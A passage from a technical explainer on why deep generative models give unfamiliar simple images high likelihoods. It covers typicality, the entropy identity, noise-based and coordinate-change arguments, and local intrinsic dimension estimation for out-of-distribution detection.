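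A test of something other than length could catch that vector, but someone has to choose what to test. The average of the 3,072 coordinates, like the length, barely varies between samples, and it stays within a few hundredths of 0. The centre of the Gaussian has an average of exactly 0, so it is typical by this measure, while a vector of 3,072 ones, which has the typical length, is about 55 standard deviations out. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses this pair of measures to argue that the choice of a typical set is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that for any score that reduces an input to a single number, apart from degenerate cases, some other distribution produces exactly the same scores as the training distribution. A detector that uses the score does no better than chance against that other distribution.

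These objections show that typicality can't be a complete test, but typicality still explains how an input can have very high density and yet never appear among the samples. It doesn't explain why simple images in particular have such high density.

### The entropy identity

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a reason that does concern simple images. Let P be the training distribution, Q the distribution of the unseen images with density q, and p_θ the model's density. The average log-likelihood of the unseen images splits into two parts:

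E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = E_Q[log q(x)] − E_Q[log (q(x) / p_θ(x))] = −H(Q) − KL(Q ‖ p_θ)

The average for the training distribution splits in the same way. Subtracting the first from the second gives

E_P[log p_θ(x)] − E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − KL(P ‖ p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

A likelihood threshold needs the average log-likelihood to be higher on in-distribution data P than on out-of-distribution data Q. Training reduces KL(P ‖ p_θ) but doesn't change the entropies H(P) and H(Q). If H(Q) is far enough below H(P), the average is lower on P even for a perfect model, for which KL(P ‖ p_θ) is zero.

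Suppose P is the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the model equals P, and Q is a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.5 in every coordinate. Q's samples lie near radius 27.7, so a detector that measured the radius would make practically no errors. In natural-logarithm units, the terms are:

- KL(Q ‖ p_θ) = 977
- KL(P ‖ p_θ) = 0
- H(Q) − H(P) = −2,129

The gap is 977 − 2,129 = −1,152, so inputs from Q have log-likelihoods 1,152 higher on average. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, to bound how often the reversal occurs in individual pairs. With these numbers, the input from Q has the higher likelihood in at least 99.8% of pairs. If the two distributions swap roles, so that the narrow Gaussian supplies the training data, the gap is positive and the threshold works, so the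 identity reproduces the asymmetry of the paradox.

The 2018 results allow a rough version of this calculation for images. Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 when trained on CIFAR-10, and 2.057 on SVHN when trained on SVHN. If both models fitted perfectly, these figures would be the two entropies. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 2.389 on SVHN, so KL(Q ‖ p_θ) would be 2.389 − 2.057, or 0.332. The gap is then

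0.332 − 0 + 2.057 − 3.464 = −1.075

which is the reversal that Nalisnick and colleagues measured. The mismatch between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 model lowers SVHN's log-likelihood by about 1,020 bits per image, but the difference in entropy is more than four times as large. Neither model fits perfectly, so the true division between the terms is uncertain. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure it, because estimating entropy in thousands of dimensions is difficult.

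The identity also sheds light on two of the detectors. Typicality compares the sum KL(Q ‖ p_θ) + H(Q) with its in-distribution counterpart, so it fails whenever a large mismatch and a low entropy happen to add up to the usual value. The likelihood ratio avoids this. If r is the density of the background model, the average ratio for the unseen images is

E_Q[log p_θ(x) − log r(x)] = KL(Q ‖ r) − KL(Q ‖ p_θ)

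and H(Q) has cancelled. The formula shows a weakness too, since unseen images that lie far from the background model get a high ratio. That may be why the ratio failed when Kim and Yoon trained on MNIST and tested on Fashion-MNIST.

Because the identity is algebraic, it holds for bad models as well as good ones and can't show by itself that the CIFAR-10 model is good. The identity also requires P and Q to have densities in the full pixel space. Data confined to a lower-dimensional surface have no such density, and their entropy in that space is minus infinity.

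### Raising the entropy with noise

If low entropy causes the reversal, raising the entropy of the unseen images should undo it. Kim and Yoon first tested this by training Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, then adding Gaussian noise only to the SVHN test images. A real detector could not do this, because it does not know in advance which images are out of distribution. The AUROC rose steadily as the noise grew stronger, and came close to 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, or roughly 2.6 grey levels out of 256.

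The identity predicts a turning point near that value. Images with independent noise added have at least the entropy of the noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.7 grey levels has an entropy of 3.46 bits per coordinate, which equals the average negative log-likelihood that the 2018 Glow model gave CIFAR-10. If any stronger noise is added to SVHN, its average log-likelihood under that model cannot be higher than CIFAR-10's.

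A practical detector has to work without being told which images to perturb, so Kim and Yoon made the noise depend on how unfamiliar an image looks. Their method, SPEM, passes each training image through ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and stores its features. For a test image, it finds the highest cosine similarity λ between the image's features and the stored ones. It then adds noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the image and scores the result by its likelihood under the flow. An image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise of about 10 grey levels, and one with 0.6 gets about 41.

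They compared this with several alternatives on five pairs of datasets, each tested in both directions. One alternative gives the flow only the noise, scaled by 0.1 instead of 0.4. Another uses λ itself as the score, without any flow. The figures are AUROCs for the residual flow.

| Training data / unseen data | Likelihood | Typicality | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
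| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.026 | 0.887 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.028 | 0.878 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.016 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.635 | 0.363 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
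| SVHN / CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.608 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 0.979 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM is far better than plain likelihood on the pairs that show the paradox and no worse on the others. But similarity alone does as well or better on nine of the ten pairs, and Kim and Yoon state that they do not claim to surpass it. ResNet-152 was trained on more than a million labelled photographs, and its features already separate these datasets.

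Kim and Yoon read the noise-only result as evidence that the flow's ranking depends more on entropy than on image content. That is hard to accept, because a flow that receives only noise can measure little except the noise's strength, which is a function of λ. The result reflects the information ResNet-152 extracts from the images.

To find out whether the flow adds anything, they replaced λ with random numbers that separated the two datasets only moderately. With SVHN as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the test, SPEM scored 0.816 and the random numbers alone scored 0.759. But plain likelihood scores 0.997 on that pair, so combining it with the random numbers lost most of the flow's ability to tell the datasets apart.

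The first experiment is better evidence because it changed only the images. But noise also makes pixels hard to predict from their neighbours, which may raise KL(Q ‖ p_θ) as well as the entropy. When Kim and Yoon used pure noise as the unseen data, the CelebA model rejected it at much lower strengths than the CIFAR-10 model did, although Kim and Yoon consider the two datasets about equal in entropy. They concluded that differences in entropy can't be the whole explanation.

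### Changing the coordinates

A density also depends on how the data are described. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the principle that an invertible change of description should not alter which inputs count as anomalies. A photograph is equally strange whether it is stored as pixels or in another form that can be converted back to exactly the same pixels. Densities violate this principle because an invertible map, as in a flow, divides the density at each point by the factor by which it stretches the space around that point.

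Suppose a number x between 0 and 1 has density 2x. The density is 0.4 at x = 0.2 and 1.6 at x = 0.8, so the second point looks four times as normal as the first. A density threshold that accepts 95% of the probability mass rejects every x below 0.224, including x = 0.2.

The same data can be described by z = x³, which is invertible on this interval. The density of z is the original density divided by the derivative, 2x / 3x² = 2/(3x). This is 3.33 at x = 0.2 and 0.83 at x = 0.8, so the ranking of the two points reverses. A threshold that accepts 95% of the mass now rejects every x above 0.975 and accepts x = 0.2. With z = x², the density is 1 everywhere, so likelihood can't be used to rank the points. A typicality test can't distinguish them either, because every point has a log density of 0 and the entropy is also 0.

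Both effects carry over to any number of dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh use a known construction that maps any distribution with positive density on a convex region to a uniform distribution on a cube. They also show how to build a map that changes only one coordinate and gives every point whatever density one chooses.

The Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions gives a less artificial example. If we describe each point by its distance r from the centre and a set of angles, the density gains a factor of r to the power 3,071. The density is then zero at the centre and, along any fixed direction, peaks near radius 55.4, so the high density at the centre was partly a product of the coordinates.

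This proves that the density of a perfect model can't be a universal measure of strangeness. But it gives little reason to expect high densities for house numbers in particular, because for any dataset, some change of coordinates would favour it. The paradox occurs in ordinary pixel coordinates and consistently favours simple images. A defender of likelihood can answer that the choice of coordinates is a legitimate assumption, and that pixels are a reasonable choice because nearby pixel values look alike. Le Lan and Dinh make a similar point when they ask researchers to state such assumptions openly.

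A smooth invertible change of coordinates preserves the probability mass of a region and the dimension of a surface. It also preserves the ratio of two densities, because the stretching factor cancels.

### Worse models that detect better

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports an experiment in which worse density models made better detectors, the opposite of what we should expect if density were the right quantity to threshold. The researchers fitted a Gaussian mixture to the features that a ResNet-50 classifier computes for ImageNet photographs, with one Gaussian for each class and a covariance matrix estimated from the data. They then moved the covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. At each step, the likelihood of ImageNet images fell and the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs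 from other classes, rose.

They found a weaker form of the same conflict in flows. Among RealNVP models of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with the lowest likelihoods detected CIFAR-10 poorly, but past a certain point further gains in likelihood made detection worse.

Their explanation, like that of Zhang and colleagues, is that the best score depends on the ratio of the in-distribution density to the OOD density, which p(x) alone does not determine. Suppose the training data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, the OOD data follow one with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. Thresholding the density of a perfect model of the training data gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model with its mean at −3 describes the training data badly but reaches 0.921, the best any detector can achieve on these two distributions.

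The bad model does better because its error happens to point away from the OOD data. If the OOD data had a mean of −2 instead, the bad model's AUROC would be 0.081, while the perfect model's would still be 0.855. Nobody could choose the right error without knowing the OOD data. The gain in the ImageNet experiment might likewise not hold for other unseen datasets. That experiment also concerns classifier features and photographs of similar kinds. The problem in pixel space is more severe, because the ranking is reversed and not just imperfect.

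Another result in the same paper fits the view that the model is at fault. The Diffusion Transformer that failed to flag textures had been trained on ImageNet, yet it often reconstructed noisy pictures of textures accurately. It detected photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist reasonably well. The researchers attribute the failure on textures to the model's inductive biases, the patterns that its design leads it to learn.

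### Whether the two kinds of image overlap

The centre of a Gaussian is a possible but extremely rare sample. Typicality can explain a perfect model's failure only if images of house numbers are also possible but rare samples from the true distribution of CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two datasets' distributions have disjoint supports, which would rule this out.

Their objection also applies to the other arguments. If the supports are disjoint, KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite, and the average log-likelihood of house numbers under a perfect model is minus infinity, however low their entropy is. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede this, and add that poor fit may be part of the problem, since nobody observes such likelihoods. Changing coordinates does not help either, because it multiplies the density by a finite factor, so a density of zero stays zero. Le Lan and Dinh avoid the case by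 assuming that the density is positive everywhere.

The objection is weaker against a trained model. A flow with a Gaussian base gives every image a positive density, so a house number is a possible sample from the flow. The 2019 typicality paper was about the model's typical set, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The arguments from typicality and entropy can therefore correctly explain why the trained model gives house numbers high likelihoods but never generates them, even if a perfect model would neither generate them nor give them high likelihoods.

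Entropy is a property of a whole distribution, so a detector can't compute it from a single image. Typicality applies to a single image, but it uses only the likelihood, and two very different datasets can have the same likelihoods. To improve on both, a detector would need a second quantity that it can compute for each input and that differs between a photograph and a house number.

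## The view that simple images occupy thin regions with little probability

Kamkari and colleagues measure an image's complexity by its local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of directions in which the data around it vary. On their account, a model's density extends in fewer directions around an image of a house number than around a photograph, so the density near the house number can be very high even though the region holds almost no probability. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, who proposed the entropy identity, also co-wrote this paper. The paper describes the two accounts as partly aligned, with LID replacing entropy.

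### Manifolds and local intrinsic dimension

A manifold is a smooth surface of some dimension inside a larger space. For example, a circle in the plane has ambient dimension 2 because each of its points has two coordinates. The circle itself has dimension 1 because a point moving along it can only go forwards or backwards. A small enough piece of the circle looks like a straight segment, just as a small enough piece of a k-dimensional manifold looks like flat k-dimensional space.

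According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data lie on or near manifolds of much lower dimension than the ambient space. A photograph of a dog stays realistic if the dog turns its head or the light changes, but almost any other change to its 3,072 pixel values only adds noise.

A dataset can also lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions. Suppose the plane contains the circle and a separate filled disc. The LID of a point is the dimension of the manifold that contains it, so it is 1 on the circle and 2 in the disc. Unlike entropy, LID is defined at each point, so it can differ between two images in the same dataset.

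Kamkari and colleagues distinguish three manifolds, each of which may consist of several pieces:

- M_in, where the training distribution concentrates.
- M_out, where the unfamiliar images lie.
- M_θ, where the trained model concentrates its density (θ stands for the network's weights).

For a perfect model, M_θ would equal M_in, but in the paradox M_θ also includes M_out. The LID in the geometric account always refers to M_θ, because a detector has only the trained model and the image being tested. This LID is the number of dimensions the model's density has around that image, which may differ from the true dimension of the image's dataset.

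Like Zhang and colleagues, Kamkari and colleagues assume that M_in and M_out do not overlap, so the high density that a model assigns to house numbers is an error. The geometric account explains how a model can make this error and still generate good samples.

### A mixture of two Gaussians

The central example is a model of three-dimensional data with two Gaussian components:

p(x) = (1 − δ) N(x; μ_in, Σ_in) + δ N(x; μ_out, Σ_out)

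Σ_in = diag(σ², σ², ε²) and Σ_out = diag(ε², σ², ε²)

The centres μ_in and μ_out lie far apart. The weight δ is tiny, so nearly every sample comes from the component around μ_in, which represents the training data. Because the width σ is much larger than the thickness ε, the component around μ_in is shaped like a flat disc and the one around μ_out like a thin rod. When distances as small as ε are ignored, the LID is 2 at μ_in and 1 at μ_out.

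The peak density of a Gaussian is inversely proportional to the product of its standard deviations, so

p(μ_out) / p(μ_in) = [δ / (σε²)] / [(1 − δ) / (σ²ε)] ≈ δσ/ε

The rare component is denser at its centre than the common component is at its own whenever ε is smaller than σδ. With σ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁷ and δ = 10⁻⁶, it is 10 times as dense there, yet only one sample in a million comes from the rare component.

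Kamkari and colleagues explain this through volume, which they define informally as the ratio of mass to density. For these components, the volume is proportional to

ε³ (σ/ε)^LID

This volume is 10⁻⁷ for the disc and 10⁻¹⁴ for the rod. The rod has a millionth of the disc's mass in a ten-millionth of the disc's volume, so its density is ten times as high. The logarithm of this volume is the entropy of the component, up to a constant, so the example is the entropy argument applied to a single region of one model.

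As in the uniform example of Zhang and colleagues, the error has almost no effect on the training objective, because it lowers the average log-likelihood of the training data by only about 0.000001.

### Larger gaps in dimension

If the two components differ by m dimensions instead of one, the density ratio becomes

p(μ_out) / p(μ_in) ≈ δ (σ/ε)^m

If the gap m in dimension is large, the region doesn't have to be extremely thin. For example, if σ is only 10 times ε and m is 100, the factor (σ/ε)^m is 10¹⁰⁰. A component with weight δ = 10⁻⁹⁹ is then still 10 times as dense as the common one, although no one could ever draw enough samples to see it.

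The formula also gives the gap in dimension that the CIFAR-10 example would need. In 2018, the geometric mean density of SVHN images under Glow was about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of CIFAR-10 test images. If σ is 10 times ε, SVHN images have less mass than CIFAR-10 images only if the gap exceeds 994 dimensions, about a third of the 3,072 coordinates. If the ratio is 256, the full range of pixel values relative to a single grey level, the gap must still exceed 412. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula was derived for two simple Gaussians, but they show that a difference of a few dozen dimensions could not by itself explain the reversal.

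### How mass grows around a point

A more general argument concerns the probability that a sample falls within a distance R of a point x. Suppose the density near x is roughly constant across a region that extends in k of the d dimensions and has thickness ε in the others. A ball whose radius R lies between ε and σ sticks out of the region in the d − k thin directions and stays inside it in the other k. Leaving out constant factors, the mass in the ball is

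mass ≈ p(x) · ε^(d−k) · R^k

Taking logarithms gives

log mass ≈ log p(x) + (d − k) log ε + k log R

LID is therefore the slope of log mass against log radius. The density sets the starting level, and LID sets how fast the mass grows as the ball widens. In the mixture above, the masses around the two centres are:

| Radius of the ball | Mass around μ_in (LID 2) | Mass around μ_out (LID 1) |
|---|---|---|
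| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻²³ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |

Between the last two rows, the radius grows a hundredfold. The mass around μ_in grows by a factor of 10,000 and the mass around μ_out by a factor of 100, giving slopes of 2 and 1. At the smallest radii, the ball around μ_out holds ten times more mass, as the densities imply, but above a radius of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ the ball around μ_in holds more. Likelihood reflects how the two points compare only at vanishingly small radii, so Kamkari and colleagues consider both the density and the LID of an input before judging whether it has much probability around it.

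### From a heuristic to a proof

Kamkari and colleagues reached the same slope by a different route, which they present as a heuristic. They start from a result that Tempczyk and colleagues published in 2022. If one adds Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation s to a distribution on a manifold, the noisy density at a point x of the manifold follows

log ρ_s(x) = (LID − d) log s + O(1)

where O(1) is a remainder that stays bounded as s shrinks. The density falls as the noise grows because the noise spreads the probability over the d − LID directions that lead off the manifold.

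The mass in a ball is the ball's volume times the average density inside it. In high dimensions, a uniform distribution on a ball of radius s√d closely resembles Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, so ρ_s(x) approximates that average. The ball's volume is proportional to s^d, which adds d to the slope of log mass against log s. This cancels the −d in the slope of log ρ_s(x), leaving the LID. The paper's formula adds an unspecified constant to the LID, but this cancellation shows that the constant is zero.

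The heuristic has two weak points. A bounded remainder can still wiggle, and so have a slope of its own, and a ball only approximately resembles Gaussian noise. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, avoided both by proving the statement about balls directly:

LID(x) = lim (R → 0) ∂ log P(a sample falls within R of x) / ∂ log R

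They require two conditions:

- The distribution lies exactly on a smooth manifold, or on several smooth manifolds of possibly different dimensions with a positive minimum distance between them.
- The density on the manifold is continuous and positive at x.

The proof follows the intuition from the circle. Once R is smaller than the distance between the manifolds, the ball intersects only the manifold that contains x. As R shrinks further, the density inside the ball becomes nearly constant. The part of the manifold inside the ball also looks more and more like a flat k-dimensional ball, whose volume is proportional to R^k.

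Leung and colleagues also proved the version with Gaussian noise, which previous work had established only for flat manifolds. That version requires a third condition, a finite average squared distance from x along its manifold, because Gaussian noise can move a point arbitrarily far.

The theorem establishes the link between LID and the growth of probability mass. But it doesn't determine how much mass each manifold holds, since the proof allows the manifolds to have any positive shares of the mass. It also concerns distributions that lie exactly on a manifold, which a normalizing flow's distribution never does.

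### Why the paradox should run one way

The geometric account predicts that only unfamiliar data of lower dimension can combine high density with negligible mass. Suppose the roles are swapped, so that the training data form the thin rod and the unfamiliar data form the disc. The disc has ten million times the rod's volume, so it would need ten million times the mass to be as dense at its centre, and about 99.99999% of the model's samples would then be unfamiliar. A model that generates good samples must therefore give unfamiliar data of higher dimension low density.

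This agrees with the asymmetry in the 2018 results. The entropy identity makes a similar prediction for dataset averages, so the asymmetry alone can't show which account is right.

A flow trained on MNIST is an awkward case for this view. It assigns higher likelihoods to images of clothing than to digits it generated itself (AUROC 0.007), although clothing looks more complicated than digits. The view can still hold if the model's density has fewer dimensions around the clothing than around the generated digits. Kamkari and colleagues expect low LIDs in such cases, and adding an LID threshold did separate the two sets. But the relevant dimension is then the one implied by the model, which we can't predict from how simple a dataset looks.

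### Why the dense regions contain simple images

The mixture has a dense, rare component by design. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that it might seem an "unbelievable coincidence" for a network's errors to fall exactly on a dataset it never saw. To explain this, they cite Kirichenko and colleagues and Schirrmeister and colleagues, who showed that flows respond to local pixel patterns shared by most natural images. These patterns explain why house numbers receive high density, and the geometry explains how they can have high density without appearing in the samples. Kamkari's *Out-of-Distribution Detection and the Likelihood Paradox* also describes the two accounts as complementary in this way.

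That explanation requires the bias to exist in models other than flows, because diffusion models show the paradox too. Kamkari and colleagues only hypothesised that other models behave similarly. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, have since found the bias in several kinds of network. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, where 1 means identical order. The rankings from a diffusion model and PixelCNN++ had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, and correlations of 0.76 and 0.90 with a ranking by JPEG compression that put the smallest files first. DINOv2's ranking hardly agreed with most of the others, which Lu and colleagues attribute to its training on much larger images.

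Lu and colleagues then trained two models on a single picture, the CIFAR-10 training image with the lowest density. At two points in training, Glow's ranking of the test images still had correlations of 0.89 and 0.84 with the fully trained Glow's ranking. For iGPT, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.94. A single complicated picture can hardly teach a network that simple images are common, so the preference for simple images probably comes from the networks or the way they are trained. Lu and colleagues do not claim to know why it arises.

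### Whether trained networks contain such regions

The Gaussian mixture proves that a region can have high density and negligible mass, but it does not show whether networks learn such regions around simple images. Karczewski and colleagues found some evidence that diffusion models contain dense regions that sampling misses. They searched for high-likelihood images starting from a partly noisy CIFAR-10 image, and the result had a higher likelihood than all 512 ordinary completions of that image at every noise level they tried.

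However, they did not measure dimension, and a point can have high density and still be missed by sampling without having a low local dimension. The centre of the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian is such a point, since the distribution around it extends equally in all directions. Only measurements of LID in trained models can show whether thinness is involved.

### Whether low dimension means little mass

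Kamkari and colleagues infer that a model puts negligible probability around an image if the image's LID is low compared with that of the training data, however high its likelihood. This needs another premise, because a low-dimensional region can still hold a lot of probability if its density is high enough. If the rod in the mixture had a weight of 0.5 instead of one in a million, its LID would still be 1, but half of all samples would come from it.

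Kamkari and colleagues point out that M_out has zero volume in the ambient space, so a model can make the dense region around it arbitrarily small. This does not distinguish M_out from M_in, which is also a lower-dimensional manifold and so also has zero volume. The difference between them has to come from how the model spreads its density around each.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, provide a test on real images. They trained a network to output log densities directly, using grey 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet photographs, and evaluated it on 50,000 test images. To estimate the dimension around each image, they added noise of variance t, used the model to remove as much of it as possible, and divided the remaining squared error by t. A good denoiser can remove the noise that pushes an image off the manifold but not the noise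 along it, so each dimension of the manifold contributes about t to the error.

Images with higher density had lower local intrinsic dimension. The higher-density images typically showed a small object on a blank background, while those with the lowest density were full of fine texture. This supports the geometric account's proposed link between likelihood and dimension.

But Guth and colleagues found that the probability mass around high-density and low-density images was of the same order. The densities of the test images differed by a factor of up to about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, but differences in volume almost cancelled this out. The researchers reason that low-density images would otherwise never have appeared in a dataset of this size. A simple photograph can therefore lie in a thin region and still be an ordinary sample.

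The images in this test all came from ImageNet, so most of them were bound to lie where the distribution has appreciable mass. House numbers under a CIFAR-10 model could be different, since the regions they occupy need not have the same mass as those of photographs. Still, the result shows that low LID alone is not enough to identify such images. A detector based on LID will work only if the unfamiliar images have clearly lower LIDs than the simplest images in the training distribution.

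### Thickness and scale

The formula for volume assumes that both components have the same width σ and thickness ε. If they do not, components with the same dimension can have different volumes. Suppose the rare component is a disc like the common one, but with a thickness of 10⁻¹⁴ instead of 10⁻⁷. It has the same volume as the rod, so with a weight of one in a million it is again 10 times as dense as the common component. But both components have an LID of 2 at every radius between 10⁻⁷ and 1, so no LID threshold can separate them at those radii.

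A region with a lower LID can also have a larger volume. A rod with a thickness of 10⁻³ has an LID of 1 at radii above 10⁻³, but its volume is ten times that of the common disc. For images, the density gap reported in 2018 could come from a region that is narrower along every coordinate but has the same dimension.

Pixel values are whole numbers, so Kamkari and colleagues added random noise during training to make them continuous, a step called dequantization. This noise usually spans one grey level, which gives every dataset about the same minimum thickness and makes equal thickness more plausible for the data. But the thickness in the formula is that of the model's distribution, and no training images constrain it near images of house numbers.

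An invertible network can't flatten a Gaussian onto a lower-dimensional surface, so a flow's density always extends in all d dimensions, even if it is extremely thin in some of them. Strictly, every input to a flow therefore has an LID of d, which is 3,072 here. Kamkari and colleagues instead use a numerical version of LID that ignores directions in which the model's density is very thin, which requires choosing a threshold for thinness.

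In the mixture, both centres have an LID of 3 below a radius of 10⁻⁷, because balls that small fit inside the disc and the rod. Guth and colleagues found that the dimension of images also depends on scale. Their estimates approached the full 4,096 at the smallest noise and 0 at the largest. Over noise variances from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻², for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, almost every dimension occurred in some image.

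Changing the scale can even reverse which of two inputs has the higher LID. A narrow strip of paper is two-dimensional up close but looks like a line from further away, while a thread wound into a flat coil is one-dimensional up close but looks like a disc from further away. The strip has the higher LID at a small scale, and the coil has the higher LID at a large scale. The claim that house numbers have a lower LID than photographs therefore needs a stated scale, and evidence at one scale may not hold at another.

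### Changing the coordinates again

Dimension seems to avoid Le Lan and Dinh's objection to likelihood, which is that likelihood depends on the choice of coordinates. A smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse can turn a circle into an ellipse or a loop in space, but never into a disc. The exact LID that Leung and colleagues study stays the same under any such change of coordinates.

The numerical version lacks this protection, because stretching a thin direction makes it thick. In the mixture, for example, a smooth map can stretch the two thin directions of the rod by a factor of 10⁷ and leave the disc unchanged. The rod then extends in three dimensions and the disc in two, so their order by LID reverses. The density of the rod also falls by a factor of 10¹⁴, so a likelihood threshold alone would reject it in the new coordinates. A detector that uses both quantities is therefore less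 sensitive to this change than either threshold alone, although neither is invariant.

The mass of the rod remains one in a million throughout. A flow also preserves mass as it maps images to its Gaussian space, so Bomatter and colleagues argue that images from regions of little mass should not look like ordinary Gaussian noise there. They test for this difference directly, without estimating a dimension.

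## Measuring local intrinsic dimension with a trained model

To use the geometric account, a detector needs the dimension of the model's density around a given image x. Most methods estimate dimension from nearby samples. Local principal component analysis (local PCA), for example, takes the data points closest to x and counts the directions that account for nearly all their spread. Points from a sheet of paper spread in two directions, so the estimate is 2.

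Nearby samples cannot be used to estimate a CIFAR-10 model's LID at an image of a house number, because the model never generates such images and the nearest training photographs are too far away to show how its density behaves there. Other house numbers would give the dimension of SVHN rather than of the model, and a detector built without OOD data has no such images. Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate LID from the network itself. They ruled out LIDL (Tempczyk et al., 2022) because it trains several flows on data with different amounts of noise, and they wanted to use a single existing model.

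### Singular values of a flow

Close to a Gaussian vector z, the map by which a flow turns z into an image x behaves like a matrix J, the Jacobian, which holds the derivative of every pixel with respect to every coordinate of z. It turns a tiny ball around z into an ellipsoid around x, and the singular values of J say how far it stretches or squeezes the ball along each axis of the ellipsoid. Kamkari and colleagues compute z = f(x), take J at that point, and count:

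LID(x) ≈ number of singular values of J greater than τ

Suppose J has the singular values 2, 0.5 and 10⁻⁹. With τ = 10⁻⁶, the LID is 2 because only two singular values exceed τ. J formally has rank 3, since the Jacobian of an invertible network has no zero singular values. But a computer that stores about seven significant digits can't represent a change of 10⁻⁹ in a pixel value near 1, so in practice the image varies in only two directions.

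The likelihood's volume term depends only on the product of the same singular values, which is 10⁻⁹ here. A second image with three singular values of 10⁻³ has the same product, and so the same volume term, but its LID at τ = 10⁻⁶ is 3. LID therefore provides information that the likelihood lacks. But LID also depends heavily on τ. At τ = 10⁻², the second image's LID drops to 0 while the first image's stays at 2, so their order reverses.

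The method also needs the correct z. Earlier work found that some Glow models fail to invert on unfamiliar images, which is one reason Kamkari and colleagues used spline flows. Their spline flow trained on CelebA fully reconstructed images of house numbers.

### Scores around an image

For diffusion models, Kamkari and colleagues adapted a method that Stanczuk and colleagues proposed in 2022. It makes k slightly noisy copies of the image, evaluates the score at each, and collects the resulting vectors as the columns of a matrix S.

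Near a manifold, these vectors point almost straight back towards it, because the density falls much faster off the manifold than along it. Take a flat sheet of width 1 in three dimensions and noise with standard deviation 0.01. A noisy copy typically lies about 0.01 off the sheet, where the score has a component of about 0.01/0.01² = 100 perpendicular to the sheet, compared with about 1 or less along it. All the vectors therefore lie nearly on one line, S has a numerical rank of 1, and the LID is 3 − 1 = 2. Around a thin rod, the vectors would fill a plane and the LID would be 1. In general,

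LID(x) ≈ d − number of singular values of S greater than τ

where d is the ambient dimension. The number of copies k has to exceed d, because k vectors can't have a rank above k, and too low a rank would make the LID too high. Stanczuk and colleagues suggested four times d, or 12,288 copies of a 32 by 32 colour image.

They designed the method for variance-exploding models, which add noise without changing the image underneath. Kamkari and colleagues used variance-preserving models, which shrink the image as they add noise so that the variance stays about constant. Undoing the shrinkage adds half the noisy image to the sampler's direction, so they replaced each column, the score at a noisy copy x′, with the score plus x′/2. They call the change ad hoc and found that it barely affects the estimate. The noisy copies are nearly identical, so the change is similar to adding the same vector to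 every column, which can change the rank by at most one.

### Choosing the threshold

No single τ worked well across datasets, so Kamkari and colleagues set it separately for each model, using only training data. They ran local PCA on the training set, where every image has neighbours, and averaged the LID estimates. They drew 80 training images at random and adjusted τ by binary search, in 50 steps from a starting range of 0 to 10¹⁰, until the model's average LID on those images matched the local PCA average.

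The search for τ has to run in opposite directions for flows and diffusion models. Raising τ lowers a flow's LID estimate, because large singular values correspond to directions along the manifold, but it raises a diffusion model's estimate, because there they correspond to directions off the manifold. The paper describes only the rule for diffusion models, which is to increase τ when the average estimate is too low.

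Calibrating τ greatly improved detection for the flow trained on CIFAR-10. The full detector's AUROC against SVHN was 0.730 with τ fixed at 10⁻¹⁰, 0.737 with τ fixed at 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, and 0.936 with the calibrated value. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, calibration lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.951 from 0.961 and 0.957 with the same two fixed values. With the roles of the datasets swapped, calibration made no difference.

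The search uses no images of house numbers, so the improvement doesn't come from tuning on the test data. But it shows that the separation between photographs and house numbers depends on which directions count as thin, and local PCA determines that.

### Tests on data of known dimension

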